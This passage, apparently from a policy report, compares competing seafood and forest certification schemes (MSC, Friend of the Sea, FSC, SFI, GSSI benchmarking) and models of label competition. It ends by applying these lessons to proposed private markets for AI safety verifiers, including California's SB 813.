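WWF has also criticised the scheme. Innovation Forum's *Certification all at sea?* describes a leaked WWF report that alleged "troubling, systemic flaws" in MSC certification and said that no Indian Ocean tuna fishery should meet the standard, because the region lacked basic controls on fishing. WWF has not broken with MSC, however, and its global fisheries lead joined the Stakeholder Advisory Council in June 2026. The scheme has continued to grow despite such disputes. MSC says in its *Reports and brochures* that 789 fisheries, with almost a fifth of the world's wild marine catch,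 now take part in its programme.

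## The schemes that compete with the Marine Stewardship Council

About 30 seafood schemes competing with MSC had appeared by 2010, according to Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline. Potts, Wilkings and colleagues (2016), in *State of Sustainability Initiatives Review*, put the number of fishery labels at more than 50. Timber companies and landowners created FSC's main rivals in forestry, but a dolphin campaigner founded MSC's largest rival, and a state marketing agency started the one that drew most of Alaska's salmon processors away from MSC.

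### Why rivals appeared

Cost is the most obvious reason for a fishery to choose a rival scheme, since small fisheries may struggle to afford an MSC assessment. Friend of the Sea, based in Milan, and Naturland, a German organic label, both offered cheaper certificates. Naturland still certifies little wild fish. Its Nile perch project on Lake Victoria in Tanzania landed just under 10,000 tonnes when Potts and colleagues wrote.

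Naturland also has rules on social conditions, which MSC's founders left out. Other critics wanted labels to cover animal welfare or emissions from fishing boats. Dolphin-safe tuna labels address animal welfare, but they did not begin as a reaction to MSC, since the first single-issue tuna labels date from the 1970s. The growing number of labels did little for workers. Potts and colleagues found social requirements "almost entirely absent" from wild-catch standards.

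National control was a third motive. Canada, Iceland, Japan and the United States all have schemes for their own waters. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline, citing a 2016 study of territorial certification by Foley and Havice, write that these schemes aim to weaken MSC's hold on the market as well as to save money. A fishing region that depends on one foreign label has to accept any changes the label's owner demands or lose customers.

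Some food companies printed their own labels, such as Findus's Fish for Life and Iglo's Forever Food, which imitated MSC's label without any outside audit. Products with these labels sold for less than uncertified fish, whereas MSC-labelled fish in Britain cost 13 per cent more on average. Iglo later committed to MSC certification for all its wild fish.

A fishery can also win customers without a certificate. In a fishery improvement project, companies and campaigners help a fishery that cannot yet meet MSC's standard, and retailers such as Walmart buy its fish in the meantime. More than 500 fisheries were in such projects in 2014. Researchers have nicknamed these projects an "MSC-minus" label, and WWF promoted them even though it had co-founded MSC.

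### Friend of the Sea's cheaper method

Paolo Bray launched Friend of the Sea in December 2006, according to Greenpeace's *Assessment of the Friend of the Sea Fisheries and Aquaculture Certification Programme* (2009), although Friend of the Sea's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the year as 2008. Bray was also European director of the Dolphin-Safe Project, which the American environmental group Earth Island Institute ran to stop tuna fleets from encircling dolphins.

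Friend of the Sea concentrates on whether a stock is healthy now, whereas an MSC auditor spends much of an assessment judging how well the fishery is managed. Friend of the Sea relies on existing stock assessments by FAO, regional fishery bodies or national research institutes. Under its December 2008 standard, a fishery could not qualify if it discarded more than 8 per cent of its catch, or if the latest assessment classed its stock as overexploited, depleted, recovering or short of data. The auditor answered yes or no to each item on a checklist, and the fishery had to correct any failure on the more important items before it received a certificate. An audit cost €5,000 on average, by the scheme's own figures.

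In one respect this is stricter than MSC's method, which gives fisheries years to raise weak scores after certification. But the standard made an exception for traditional fisheries, which could fish an overexploited stock if they took no more than 10 per cent of the total catch, met every other requirement and set a good example of low-impact fishing.

Using existing data saves money only for fisheries that already have it. Potts and colleagues estimated that comprehensive stock assessments covered 17 to 25 per cent of the world's catch. A small fishery in a poor country is probably less likely than most to have such an assessment, so a cheap audit may not help it.

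Greenpeace approved of the scheme's low cost and of its revised standard, into which Bray had incorporated Greenpeace's criteria. It thought much less of the audits. None of the scheme's three auditors yet had accreditation for this work, so no outside body was supervising them. Greenpeace sampled about 20 audit reports and found that most were little more than completed checklists. One report approved dredging for clams in the Black Sea. Its evidence that dredging did little harm to the seabed included a consumer guide to clams from Maine, where people gather them mainly with hand rakes.

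Outsiders also had little chance to intervene. They usually learned of an assessment only after the scheme had issued the certificate, and an objection could cost them between €2,000 and €62,000. Friend of the Sea replied that it expected to be accredited in 2009 and would give outsiders more say. It now accepts evidence from them before an audit.

Criticism continued after accreditation. The Outlaw Ocean Project, a journalism organisation, asked Bray about the conflict of interest that arises when fisheries choose and pay their own auditors. Bray pointed to the scheme's recognition by the International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditation bodies. This recognition means somebody supervises the auditors, but it does not remove the conflict of interest.

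Friend of the Sea, the cheaper scheme, did better than MSC in Froese and Proelss's 2012 study of certified stocks. They concluded that 19 per cent of the 76 Friend of the Sea stocks they examined did not deserve the label, compared with 31 per cent for MSC, according to Cressey's *'Sustainable' Seafood Labels Come Under Fire*. Bray called the study the best of its kind. After Friend of the Sea dropped three of the stocks, Bray put the remaining share at 12 per cent and attributed it partly to the scheme's acceptance of data up to five years old.

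The result is less surprising because the study measured stock size and fishing pressure, which Friend of the Sea's standard also concentrates on. The study did not test for seabed damage, which was Greenpeace's concern in the Black Sea.

### Anchovy and the claim of parity with MSC

Friend of the Sea owes most of its size to anchovy. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline report that the scheme's market share grew sevenfold when it certified all the anchovy from Peru and Chile. According to FiskerForum's *Friend of the Sea becomes leading sustainable seafood certification scheme in 2008*, the scheme declared at the end of 2008 that Peru's anchovy fishery, the largest fishery in the world, met its criteria, but later accounts date the certification to 2010.

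By 2015 each of the two schemes had certified about a tenth of the world's wild catch, but they certified very different fish. The figures in the table come from Potts and colleagues.

| | MSC | Friend of the Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Certified wild catch, 2015 | 9.2 million tonnes | 9.3 million tonnes |
| Share of world wild catch | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Largest species group | Alaska pollock, 23% | Anchovy, 72% (2014) |
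| Largest source country | United States, 30% | Peru, 62% (2014) |
| Main customers | Retailers and restaurant chains | Makers of fishmeal and feed |

The schemes therefore competed less than their similar size suggests. A supermarket that wanted certified cod had little use for anchovy meal. More than 90 per cent of Friend of the Sea's catch came from developing countries, while ten developed countries supplied 89 per cent of MSC's. Most of that developing-country catch came from a few very large fisheries that could afford an MSC audit, so it is weak evidence that Friend of the Sea reached the producers MSC had neglected.

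The claim of equal size is also doubtful. *Estimated finfish numbers in wild capture certified by Friend of the Sea* compares the scheme's figure for Peruvian anchovy in 2014, 6.1 million tonnes, with the 3.14 million tonnes FAO recorded as landed that year. Using FAO's figure reduces Friend of the Sea's total for 2014 from 8.9 million tonnes to about 5.9 million. Anchovy catches vary greatly between years, so the scheme may have used the catch from a better year.

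There is no evidence that the certificate helped the anchovy either. Peru introduced quotas for individual vessels in 2009, and according to Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline, researchers generally credit those quotas with keeping the stock stable since then.

People can also disagree about who should get to eat the fish, even when the stock is healthy. The Outlaw Ocean Project raised this issue about West Africa, where fishmeal factories use whole fish and can leave local people with less food and work. Friend of the Sea replied that its requirements favour meal made from trimmings, but that it also certifies meal from whole fish if the fishery meets its standard.

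Saving Seafood (2018) reported that Friend of the Sea had certified about 770 companies by 2018, but the scheme's annual report that year still used the 2015 tonnage. Its label now also covers sunscreen, aquariums, restaurants and cruise lines. The Marine Stewardship Council reports that its own programme has grown to 15.5 million tonnes of catch, although this includes suspended fisheries and others still under assessment.

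### Alaska's salmon processors leave MSC

Alaska's salmon fishery was an early leader in MSC's programme. The state's Department of Fish and Game was the original client, the body that applies for the certificate. The department gave up that role, and the Alaska Fisheries Development Foundation took over in February 2010, according to KMXT's *Salmon packers to drop MSC certification* (2012).

The Alaska salmon fishery had trouble meeting MSC's conditions. The Fish Site's *Alaska salmon industry pulls out of MSC programme* reports that an auditor listed some 70 issues in 2007 and that about 19 were still unresolved in December 2011. Most concerned hatcheries, which release young salmon that can compete or breed with wild ones.

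In January 2012, processors that handled about 75 per cent of the harvest announced that they would stop paying for MSC certification. The foundation withdrew the fishery from reassessment, and the existing certificate ran until 29 October. Homer News' *Walmart launches 'The Alaskan'* gives cost as one reason and notes that the industry resented MSC's logo fee. It adds that MSC's concerns about hatcheries might have forced the state to manage them differently. IntraFish reported that some processors accused MSC of trying to corner the market.

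The processors switched to Responsible Fisheries Management, a new scheme that charged no logo fee. The Alaska Seafood Marketing Institute, a state agency, had hired an outside firm to develop the scheme from FAO's code and guidelines. The agency that promoted Alaskan seafood was therefore also sponsoring the standard for judging it, much as the timber industry's trade association had once run SFI.

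Part of the industry tried to stay with MSC, and an association of vessel owners became the new client. But Perishable News' *Alaska Salmon Processors Clarify MSC Salmon Position* reports that 27 processors with about 80 per cent of the catch published a letter refusing to rejoin. In August 2013 another company, Copper River Seafoods, said it would leave MSC because the draft assessment had still not settled whether salmon from Prince William Sound would qualify.

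### How Walmart changed its mind

The new certificate was worth little unless retailers accepted it. Walmart required its seafood suppliers to be certified under the MSC or an equivalent scheme, but had not defined "equivalent". In June 2013 it told Alaskan suppliers that it would stop buying salmon without an MSC certificate, according to Sackton (2014), a seafood industry analyst.

The Environmental Law Institute's *Major Retailer Lauded for Demanding Credible Fishery Certification* (2013) welcomed the decision. A year earlier, the institute had argued that FAO's code and guidelines could not serve as certification standards, because FAO wrote the code to help governments make fisheries policy. This is a serious objection, since advice on what a government should aim for does not specify when an auditor should fail a fishery.

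But Alaska had allies in Washington. Members of Congress challenged Walmart and the catering company Sodexo at hearings, and the National Park Service and the General Services Administration changed their vendor guidelines so they would not exclude fisheries that met federal rules against overfishing. Jeffrey Rice, Walmart's senior director of sustainability, told a Senate subcommittee that September that the company was "certainly not experts on fisheries management". He said Walmart had asked The Sustainability Consortium, a university-led group, to write principles for judging schemes (Rice 2013, *Testimony of Jeffrey Rice*).

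Walmart applied the principles to the Alaskan scheme and accepted it in January 2014. Sackton considered this the first independent evaluation of a seafood scheme and the first time a major retailer committed to MSC had explicitly endorsed a rival. Calling the evaluation independent overstates it, because Walmart was a member of the consortium, had asked for the principles and decided for itself whether the scheme met them. Campaign groups had threatened to leave the talks unless their experts got a larger role in interpreting the principles, but the consortium left interpretation to individual companies. Britain's timber assessments had already shown how much a result can depend on who interprets the criteria.

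Alaska's salmon fisheries had an excellent reputation, which made Walmart's original decision hard to defend. But the company reversed that decision within seven months, after the hearings, and its announcement gave no sign that it had learned anything new about the fisheries.

### National labels alongside MSC

Iceland's seafood industry created Iceland Responsible Fisheries in 2008 and had a standard by 2010, covering cod, haddock, saithe and golden redfish. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline attribute the choice of a national label to the industry's structure. A few large companies dominate Icelandic fishing, so they could agree on a label more easily than Norway's many smaller companies, which were more inclined to adopt MSC.

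The Icelandic label did not replace MSC, which certified about 415,000 tonnes of the country's catch in 2015. Many seafood exporters hold both national and MSC certificates, so they can advertise the origin of their fish and still supply customers who insist on MSC. Many forest owners similarly hold both FSC and PEFC certificates.

Alaska's scheme opened to fisheries anywhere in the United States and absorbed a separate scheme for the Gulf coast, according to GSSI's *Certified Seafood Collaborative's Responsible Fisheries Management (RFM)*. It is now called Certified Seafood International.

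### From FAO's guidelines to a common benchmark

The Nordic governments had wanted international rules to replace private certification, but FAO's 2005 guidelines on fish labels strengthened MSC instead. According to Potts and colleagues, FAO set minimum requirements to make private schemes more alike and keep them consistent with UN agreements on the sea and shared fish stocks. But anyone could use the guidelines, and Alaska later used them to build a competitor to MSC.

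Retailers still needed somebody to check whether a scheme met the guidelines. Studies sponsored by MSC and WWF had concluded that only MSC was good enough, but they were hardly neutral. The Global Sustainable Seafood Initiative (GSSI), which began with money from Germany's development agency, offered an alternative. It brought together retailers, seafood companies, campaigners and governments, and launched its Global Benchmark Tool in October 2015.

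The tool converts FAO's guidelines into a list of requirements that GSSI (2022) calls Essential Components. Reviewers compare the list with how a scheme governs itself, how it organises audits and tracks fish through the supply chain, and what its standard requires of a fishery. The scheme must meet every component that applies to it, which meant 142 for the Alaskan scheme. Britain's timber test, by contrast, let a high score on one criterion make up for a low one on another. GSSI also reviews schemes after recognition to check that they still comply.

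At the launch, a group of retailers, food-service companies and other buyers promised to accept every scheme that GSSI recognised, according to Perishable News' *GSSI Recognizes Alaska Responsible Fisheries Management Certification Program*. The Alaskan and Icelandic schemes were the first to pass, in 2016, and MSC followed in March 2017. Perishable News' *GSSI At The Heart Of New Walmart Policy* (2017) reports that Walmart then began accepting any scheme with GSSI recognition, so it no longer had to judge rival schemes itself.

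GSSI now recognises seven schemes. Its *Annual Report 2025* names five that passed the latest review: MSC, the Icelandic scheme, Certified Seafood International, Marine Eco-Label Japan and the Aquaculture Stewardship Council, which certifies fish farms. The other two are due for review in 2026. Friend of the Sea is not among the five, and the Thünen Institute's *Nachhaltigkeitszertifizierung von Fischereiprodukten* does not list it among the wild-fish labels that GSSI recognised in mid-2021.

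The schemes pay GSSI for benchmarking, but these fees made up less than a tenth of its income in 2024 and 2025, so it has little financial reason to pass a weak scheme. More than 80 per cent came from its funding partners, which now number 64. These partners may have their own reason to welcome more schemes, because retailers and fishing companies benefit from a wider choice of certificates. Both have seats on the steering board, alongside FAO and conservation groups, and one of the board's two chairs works for the fishing company American Seafoods.

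### What a common minimum leaves out

GSSI's tool, like Britain's timber policy, can be criticised for hiding how far each scheme goes beyond the minimum. A retailer that accepts every recognised scheme gives Alaska's processors no commercial reason to return to MSC and resolve its concerns about hatcheries. Sackton defends benchmarking on the grounds that it was never meant to rank schemes and that different schemes serve different purposes. That is fair to GSSI, but buyers who promise to accept all recognised schemes still treat them as equals.

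The minimum also reflects what FAO's guidelines cover. Labour conditions, one of the issues that led critics to want other labels, still need separate work. In 2025 GSSI and the Consumer Goods Forum, an industry association, set up a working group on them. In GSSI's annual report, Latiefa Behardien of the South African retailer Woolworths says human rights and the inclusion of small producers are problems that certification "alone was never designed to solve".

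For fisheries, the clearest benefit of a common benchmark is fewer audits. Since August 2025, MarinTrust, a scheme for fishmeal and fish oil, has accepted certificates from GSSI-recognised schemes in place of its own fishery assessment for whole fish. This gives those schemes an advantage in fishmeal, the market that made Friend of the Sea nominally as large as MSC.

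## Whether competition between schemes raises or lowers standards

When a retailer accepts every recognised scheme, producers can choose the easiest one. Some people expect this to start a race to the bottom, in which schemes or auditors loosen their requirements to win clients. Others expect ratcheting up, in which rival schemes tighten their standards in response to one another.

These hypotheses predict different changes to the rules. If standards ratchet up, a lenient scheme will add requirements to satisfy buyers and critics, and a strict one will add more to stay ahead. In a race to the bottom, the strict scheme relaxes its rules to stop producers from leaving, and the lenient one relaxes further. Growth in the amount of certified forest or fish is a poor test, because producers may join either when a standard becomes easier or when buyers come to value the label. Total protection matters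 most, and it depends on both how many producers join and how much each has to change.

Some rivalry is probably unavoidable. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) cites a dilemma that Bernstein and Cashore identified for anyone starting a scheme. Only a few producers can meet a strict standard, but a standard that most can meet may achieve little. Either choice leaves room for a competitor to offer the other kind of standard.

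### An invented example

In a hypothetical market of 100 producers, meeting a strict standard would cost 1 for producer 1, 2 for producer 2, and so on. Each certified producer earns a premium of 30 and provides 10 units of protection. Producers 1 to 30 join (number 30 only breaks even), so total protection is 300.

An industry association then launches a weaker standard that costs each producer 40 per cent as much as the strict one and earns a premium of 20. Producer 10 gains 20 from the strict label and would gain 16 from the weak one, so it stays. Producer 25 gains 5 from the strict label and would gain 10 from the weak one, so it switches. Producer 45 would lose money on the strict label but gains 2 from the weak one, so it joins. Altogether, 16 producers stay, 14 switch and 20 join for the first time.

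If the weak standard provides 3 units of protection per producer, the 14 producers that switch to it reduce protection by 98 units and the 20 newcomers add only 60, so total protection falls from 300 to 262. If it provides 5 units, the producers that switch reduce protection by 70 and the newcomers add 100, so the total rises to 330. The weak standard increases total protection if it provides more than about 4.1 units per producer.

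| Situation | Producers with strict label | Producers with weak label | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict label only | 30 | 0 | 300 |
| Weak label pays 20 and protects 3 | 16 | 34 | 262 |
| Weak label pays 20 and protects 5 | 16 | 34 | 330 |
| Both labels pay 30, weak one protects 3 | 0 | 75 | 225 |
| Both labels pay 30, weak one protects 5 | 0 | 75 | 375 |
| Weak label pays 10 | 30 | 0 | 300 |

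If buyers cannot tell the labels apart, both might pay producers 30. Every producer then does better under the weak standard, and the strict scheme loses all its members. Total protection could still reach 375, the highest figure in the table, but only while buyers keep paying the strict label's price for weaker protection, which they may not do for long. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) found that uncertainty about what a label requires makes it less informative, and that the responses of firms and consumers make it less informative still. Home Depot came close to this situation when it promised to prefer "certified" wood without naming a scheme.

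If buyers pay only 10 for the weak label, nobody chooses it and the strict scheme loses nothing. Campaigners who persuade retailers to distinguish between labels can therefore protect a strict scheme even if they cannot stop a weak one from opening.

The example also shows that comparing rulebooks cannot settle whether competition raises or lowers standards, because total protection fell from 300 to 262 without either scheme loosening a rule.

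### Economic models of competing labels

Fischer and Lyon's model resembles this example but lets the schemes choose their own standards. An environmental group tries to maximise environmental improvement, and an industry association tries to maximise the industry's profits. Each offers one label, and buyers understand both labels perfectly.

Firms differ in how much improvement costs them. A firm with a cost of θ per unit of improvement pays θs to meet a standard of stringency s. Buyers pay p(s) for its product, a price that rises with s but more slowly at higher levels. If there is only one label, the firm will seek it when

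p(s) − θs > p(0)

where p(0) is the price of an unlabelled product. A stricter standard gets more out of each firm that joins but attracts fewer firms, and the environmental group raises its standard until these effects balance. Under fairly general assumptions, an industry association with the market to itself would choose a weaker standard than an environmental group in the same position. *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods* found a similar difference among 51 real farm labels: those with industry sponsors demanded less and provided fewer public benefits.

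Fischer and Lyon worked out one case in full, with firms' costs spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. In the table, total improvement is each standard multiplied by the share of firms that adopt it.

| Labels available | Environmental group's standard | Share of firms | Industry's standard | Share of firms | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental group only | 9.00 | 15.6% | – | – | 1.4 |
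| Industry only | – | – | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.9 |
| Both | 9.00 | 8.4% | 1.53 | 42.3% | 1.4 |

When the industry's label is introduced alongside the environmental group's, the share of certified firms more than triples, from about 16 to 51 per cent, but total improvement does not change. The gain from newly certified firms exactly offsets the loss from firms that switch to the industry's label, as it always does in this model when costs are evenly spread. The industry association also sets a weaker standard than it would have set alone, because the firms with the lowest costs, which would have preferred a stricter standard, have chosen the environmental group's label, and the association can suit the others.

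Fischer and Lyon then ran simulations in which the costs of improving were spread unevenly among firms. A second label tended to help when a few firms could improve cheaply and most could not, because the strict label alone would have left out most of the industry. It tended to do harm when most firms had similar costs and the labels were competing for the same firms. It also did harm when only a few firms had high costs, because the strict label could have attracted most of the industry without a rival. In some simulations the environmental group loosened its standard in response to competition, and total improvement fell in every one of these.

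As an industry gains experience, more of its firms learn to improve their practices at low cost. Fischer and Lyon therefore suggest that competition between labels may be useful in the early years, and that merging them later may do more for the environment. In their model, an environmental group that enters a market with an existing industry label always improves the environmental outcome, because it would stay out if its label didn't help. An industry label that arrives second, as SFI did after FSC, always raises the industry's profits but may make the environmental outcome worse.

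The model leaves out much of what happened in forestry, including campaigns against the industry's label. It also assumes that certified firms receive a price premium. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline cite three studies that found no dockside premium for certified fish, and Tembec valued its FSC certificate mainly for keeping customers. Access to customers can motivate firms as a premium would, but only if buyers prefer the stricter label.

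Many seafood labels compete more over what they cover, such as dolphins or working conditions, than over how strict they are. The model in Heyes and Martin's *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs* (2017) fits these labels better. In this model, each label belongs to a non-governmental organisation (NGO) and covers a different issue, and buyers differ in which issue they care about most (Martin 2017, *Essays on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*). Firms are identical and can carry only one label. Each NGO cares only about the social benefit that its own label produces.

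With a fixed number of NGOs, competition raises standards. Each new label lowers them, because NGOs must then make their labels more appealing to firms. Lower standards are not necessarily a loss. In many versions of the model, there are too many labels and each is stricter than is best for society, so new entrants correct some of the excess strictness. An established NGO can also respond to the threat of competition by narrowing what its label covers. Heyes and Martin (2018), in *Inefficient NGO labels*, found that this can deter rivals and leave society worse off.

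*Public, Private and Nonprofit Regulation for Environmental Quality* (Bottega and De Freitas, 2009) models a single producer with no rival labels. It compares certification by an NGO or a for-profit certifier with a legal minimum standard, and concludes that a private certifier reduces the scope for government to intervene. Fischer and Lyon cite an earlier model in which a voluntary label does harm by weakening political support for a better mandatory rule. This risk is relevant to the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which was created partly to improve the political climate for the timber industry. Even a scheme that raises its standard every few years could reduce total protection if it keeps a stronger law from passing.

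### How the forest schemes' rules changed

Forestry is the usual test case for whether competition ratchets standards up. Cashore, Auld and colleagues looked to it for lessons in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (2007), and Overdevest presented it as a case of ratcheting standards in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010). Researchers who share this view point to how schemes respond to their rivals and to international supply chains that push schemes to become more alike.

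SFI's early history fits this account well, since the scheme adopted outside audits, a separate board and a product label while campaigners were pressing retailers to prefer FSC. This suggests that competition raises standards only when critics can compare the weaker scheme with a stricter one and buyers have a reason to care about the comparison.

The most detailed later study, *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020), points out that scholars disagreed about whether FSC and SFI were converging partly because they measured stringency differently. Some looked at a standard's scope, or how many issues it covers. Others looked at its prescriptiveness, or how far it imposes specific mandatory requirements, and others at the performance levels it sets, such as the maximum size of a clearcut.

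Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the two schemes' US standards on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. The standards were fairly similar in scope, and their scope changed little. Both became more prescriptive, but FSC's increased more, widening the gap in a pattern the researchers call "upwardly divergent". Cashore and colleagues had predicted in 2004 that the schemes would move closer together without ever meeting.

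SFI's standard often used language similar to FSC's but left out the mandatory thresholds, which are more costly for companies to meet. For example, FSC's US standard normally requires companies to map old-growth forest as conservation forest, whereas SFI's asks them to support programmes to conserve it. FSC's new requirements were also more likely to impose costs on companies. Many of SFI's additions may even have benefited companies, so a count of new rules would overstate how much SFI had tightened its standard.

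These results do not fit well with a race to the bottom, at least in the written rules. They only partly support ratcheting up, since SFI tightened its rules but did not catch up with its rival. They also do not show that competition caused the changes. For example, both schemes began to address carbon emissions in 2010, and Judge-Lord and colleagues could not tell whether one was copying the other or both were responding to something else.

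Kadam's doctoral thesis, *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification* (2022), found more convergence. It compared the general principles and criteria of FSC and SFI with three sets of international forestry guidelines between 1990 and 2015. Both schemes moved closer to the guidelines on ecological and social matters, and FSC may have influenced the ecological content of the others. SFI's changes coincided with its move from an industry programme to an independent organisation.

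Kadam's findings are compatible with a widening gap in the United States, because the thesis deliberately left out the detailed national indicators, where Judge-Lord and colleagues found many of the differences. Two standards can cover the same subjects in similar terms while one requires much more of a logger. A buyer who reads only the headings could conclude that the schemes have become interchangeable.

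Stricter rules may also fail to change much in the forest, especially if auditors are lenient. Kadam's thesis did find positive associations between both schemes and environmental outcomes, with some qualifications. For SFI, the outcome was how often loggers in Georgia followed the recommended harvesting practices. This evidence is useful because so few researchers have measured SFI's effects. But in the invented example's terms, it suggests only that SFI's protection is above zero, and the argument depends on whether it is closer to 3 or to 5.

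### Canadian companies and intact forests

A strict scheme is under the most pressure to relax its standards when its largest members threaten to leave. FSC faced this pressure in Canada after it decided in 2014 to protect more of the large undisturbed areas known as intact forest landscapes.

*The World Needs Sustainable Forestry*, an article by the American environmental group NRDC, describes the reaction to the new policy. Trade groups and others in the industry argued that it would deprive companies of much of the wood they needed. The largest Canadian operators began promoting SFI, and some companies let their FSC certificates expire. FSC's certified area in Canada fell from 54.4 million hectares in December 2015 to 52.4 million in April 2016. The loss was less than 4 per cent, but it happened within four months, and Canada had more FSC-certified forest than any other country, over a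 quarter of the world total.

NRDC endorses only FSC and took most of its criticisms of SFI from the campaign group formerly called ForestEthics, so it is not a neutral judge of the two standards. It accuses SFI of encouraging a race to the bottom, but the companies' departures do not show that either scheme was loosening its rules. They are more like the invented example, where producers moved to an existing weaker standard. Such moves can still reduce protection, and when FSC tightened its rules, it may have made them more likely by raising the cost of staying.

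FSC continued to pursue stricter rules. According to *Biodiversity Conservation through Forest Certification*, it made its international standards more prescriptive, with new indicators on biodiversity, and national groups in Canada, Sweden and Russia began revising their own standards to match. FSC made the change because of criticism that its rules varied too much between countries, so it seems to have been answering its critics more than competing with SFI.

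This policy hurt FSC's growth, which stalled in North America after 2014 while SFI kept expanding. Isman found that the policy also deterred some logging companies in Russia.

FSC has relaxed its rules elsewhere, notably its cut-off date for plantations. But countries such as Indonesia had long complained about the old date, so this is weak evidence that a rival scheme forced the change. In Canada, where a rival was clearly putting pressure on FSC, it mostly accepted slower growth rather than relax its standards.

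### Whether controversy does more good than harm

Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline are more optimistic about rivalry, based mainly on their review of research on MSC. They argue that controversy over environmental standards is inevitable because companies and campaigners want different things. People who dislike one standard create another, and the competing schemes criticise each other. Controversy grows when outsiders cannot easily see what producers do or what effect it has, as in fisheries.

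Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline expect two benefits from controversy over certification standards. First, a wider choice of schemes lets producers with different costs and abilities find one they can manage, so more of them become certified. Second, critics expose weaknesses in each standard, which pushes the schemes to correct them. They acknowledge that many labels confuse buyers and that easy schemes can draw producers away from demanding ones, but conclude that controversy does more good than harm, provided that buyers can still learn something useful from the labels.

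The second benefit has good support in forestry, where SFI changed under criticism. The first is less convincing because wider certification does not always mean more protection. In Fischer and Lyon's evenly spread case, three times as many firms had a label, but the environment gained nothing. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline report that certified wild catch grew by 36 per cent a year between 2003 and 2015, but the share of the world's marine stocks within biologically sustainable limits had fallen from 90 per cent in 1974 to 69 per cent in 2013, with no overall recovery. Most fish were still uncertified, so this does not prove that the labels failed, but it does show that growth in certification is a poor measure of the state of fish stocks.

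Their main example of harmless competition is also unusual, because Friend of the Sea and MSC mostly served different markets. FSC and SFI compete for many of the same forests and retailers. In Fischer and Lyon's simulations, a second label was most likely to do harm in that situation.

Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline advise NGOs and businesses to consider merging standards that hardly differ, because near-identical labels confuse buyers and force producers to pay for several certificates. FSC and SFI could not easily merge, because their mandatory thresholds differ and they would first have to agree on common ones.

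## The emerging market for AI safety verifiers

Forest and fishery schemes wrote their own standards and needed no government's permission to start. By contrast, under most plans for checking AI safety, the government would approve the private bodies that do the checking, and in some versions it would also decide what they must achieve. Connecticut, Illinois and California all passed laws on such checks between May and September 2026, and a bill in Congress would go further. The market has barely begun. No state can approve a verifier under these laws before 2027, and the first compulsory audits are due in 2028.

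### Regulatory markets

In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes and licenses competing private regulators, and companies must buy these regulators' services. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, and Jack Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, first published the idea in December 2019. The journal version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), describes two weaknesses in existing approaches. Governments struggle to turn broad goals for AI into technical requirements, and they work more slowly than the industry. They often leave the details to industry standards bodies, but many of these details are value judgments, such as how much risk to accept in return for innovation. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make those judgments and private regulators to work out the technical methods.

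In one of their examples, a government might limit how often banks approve fraudulent transactions. A private regulator that wanted a licence would have to show that its methods could meet the limit, and every bank would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulator might write rules and penalise violations, as a government agency would. It might also require banks to let its software sample their transactions automatically. The government would audit the regulator.

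That audit is the main safeguard against a race to the bottom. A regulator that attracted banks by being lenient would let fraud rise above the limit and so risk losing its licence. Britain's timber assessments had no such check, because assessors judged schemes on their documents rather than on the condition of certified forests.

However, the safeguard depends on outcomes a government can measure. Fraud is common enough to count, but the worst AI accidents would be rare. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year under a lenient regulator and 0.2 per cent under a strict one. The lenient regulator would still have a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 98 per cent for the strict regulator, so a clean record would hardly help the government tell them apart. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

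They also hope private regulators will operate across borders, licensed by each government whose market they serve. Governments could agree to recognise each other's tests, or set different requirements and accept that the service would cost more.

### Ball's voluntary version

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary system for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. A private body would check that each participating developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims when customers misused its models. For example, if a customer used a model to commit fraud, the victims could not sue the developer for damages.

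Ball, who now works at OpenAI, argued that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that government could instead authorise several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. These bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. Ball preferred that they oversee companies rather than individual models, because developers were already updating models almost every week.

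This arrangement could easily reward leniency. If every authorised body offers the same legal protection, a developer gains nothing legally by choosing a strict one. In the previous section's invented example, every certified producer chose the weaker label once both labels earned the same premium. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, with government authorising and overseeing the private bodies. Developers would also remain liable for harm that did not involve misuse by a customer, which gives them a reason to want a competent check.

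But a developer that dislikes the terms can stay out. Hadfield and Clark's proposal would avoid this problem by requiring companies to buy the service, but this requires a legislature willing to compel them.

### California approves verifiers but does not require companies to use them

California's SB 813 was initially close to Ball's plan. According to an analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee (2026), the bill came from Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, where Ball was then a fellow. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how the bill's legal protection for developers shrank. In an early version, certification was an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage, so a developer could have defeated such a claim by showing that its model was certified. The next version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption, under which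 a court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version removed the presumption.

The act that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains none of that protection. Under its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit followed a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court can weigh the audit alongside other evidence. The clause does not require any particular kind of auditor, so a developer gains little in court by choosing a state-approved one.

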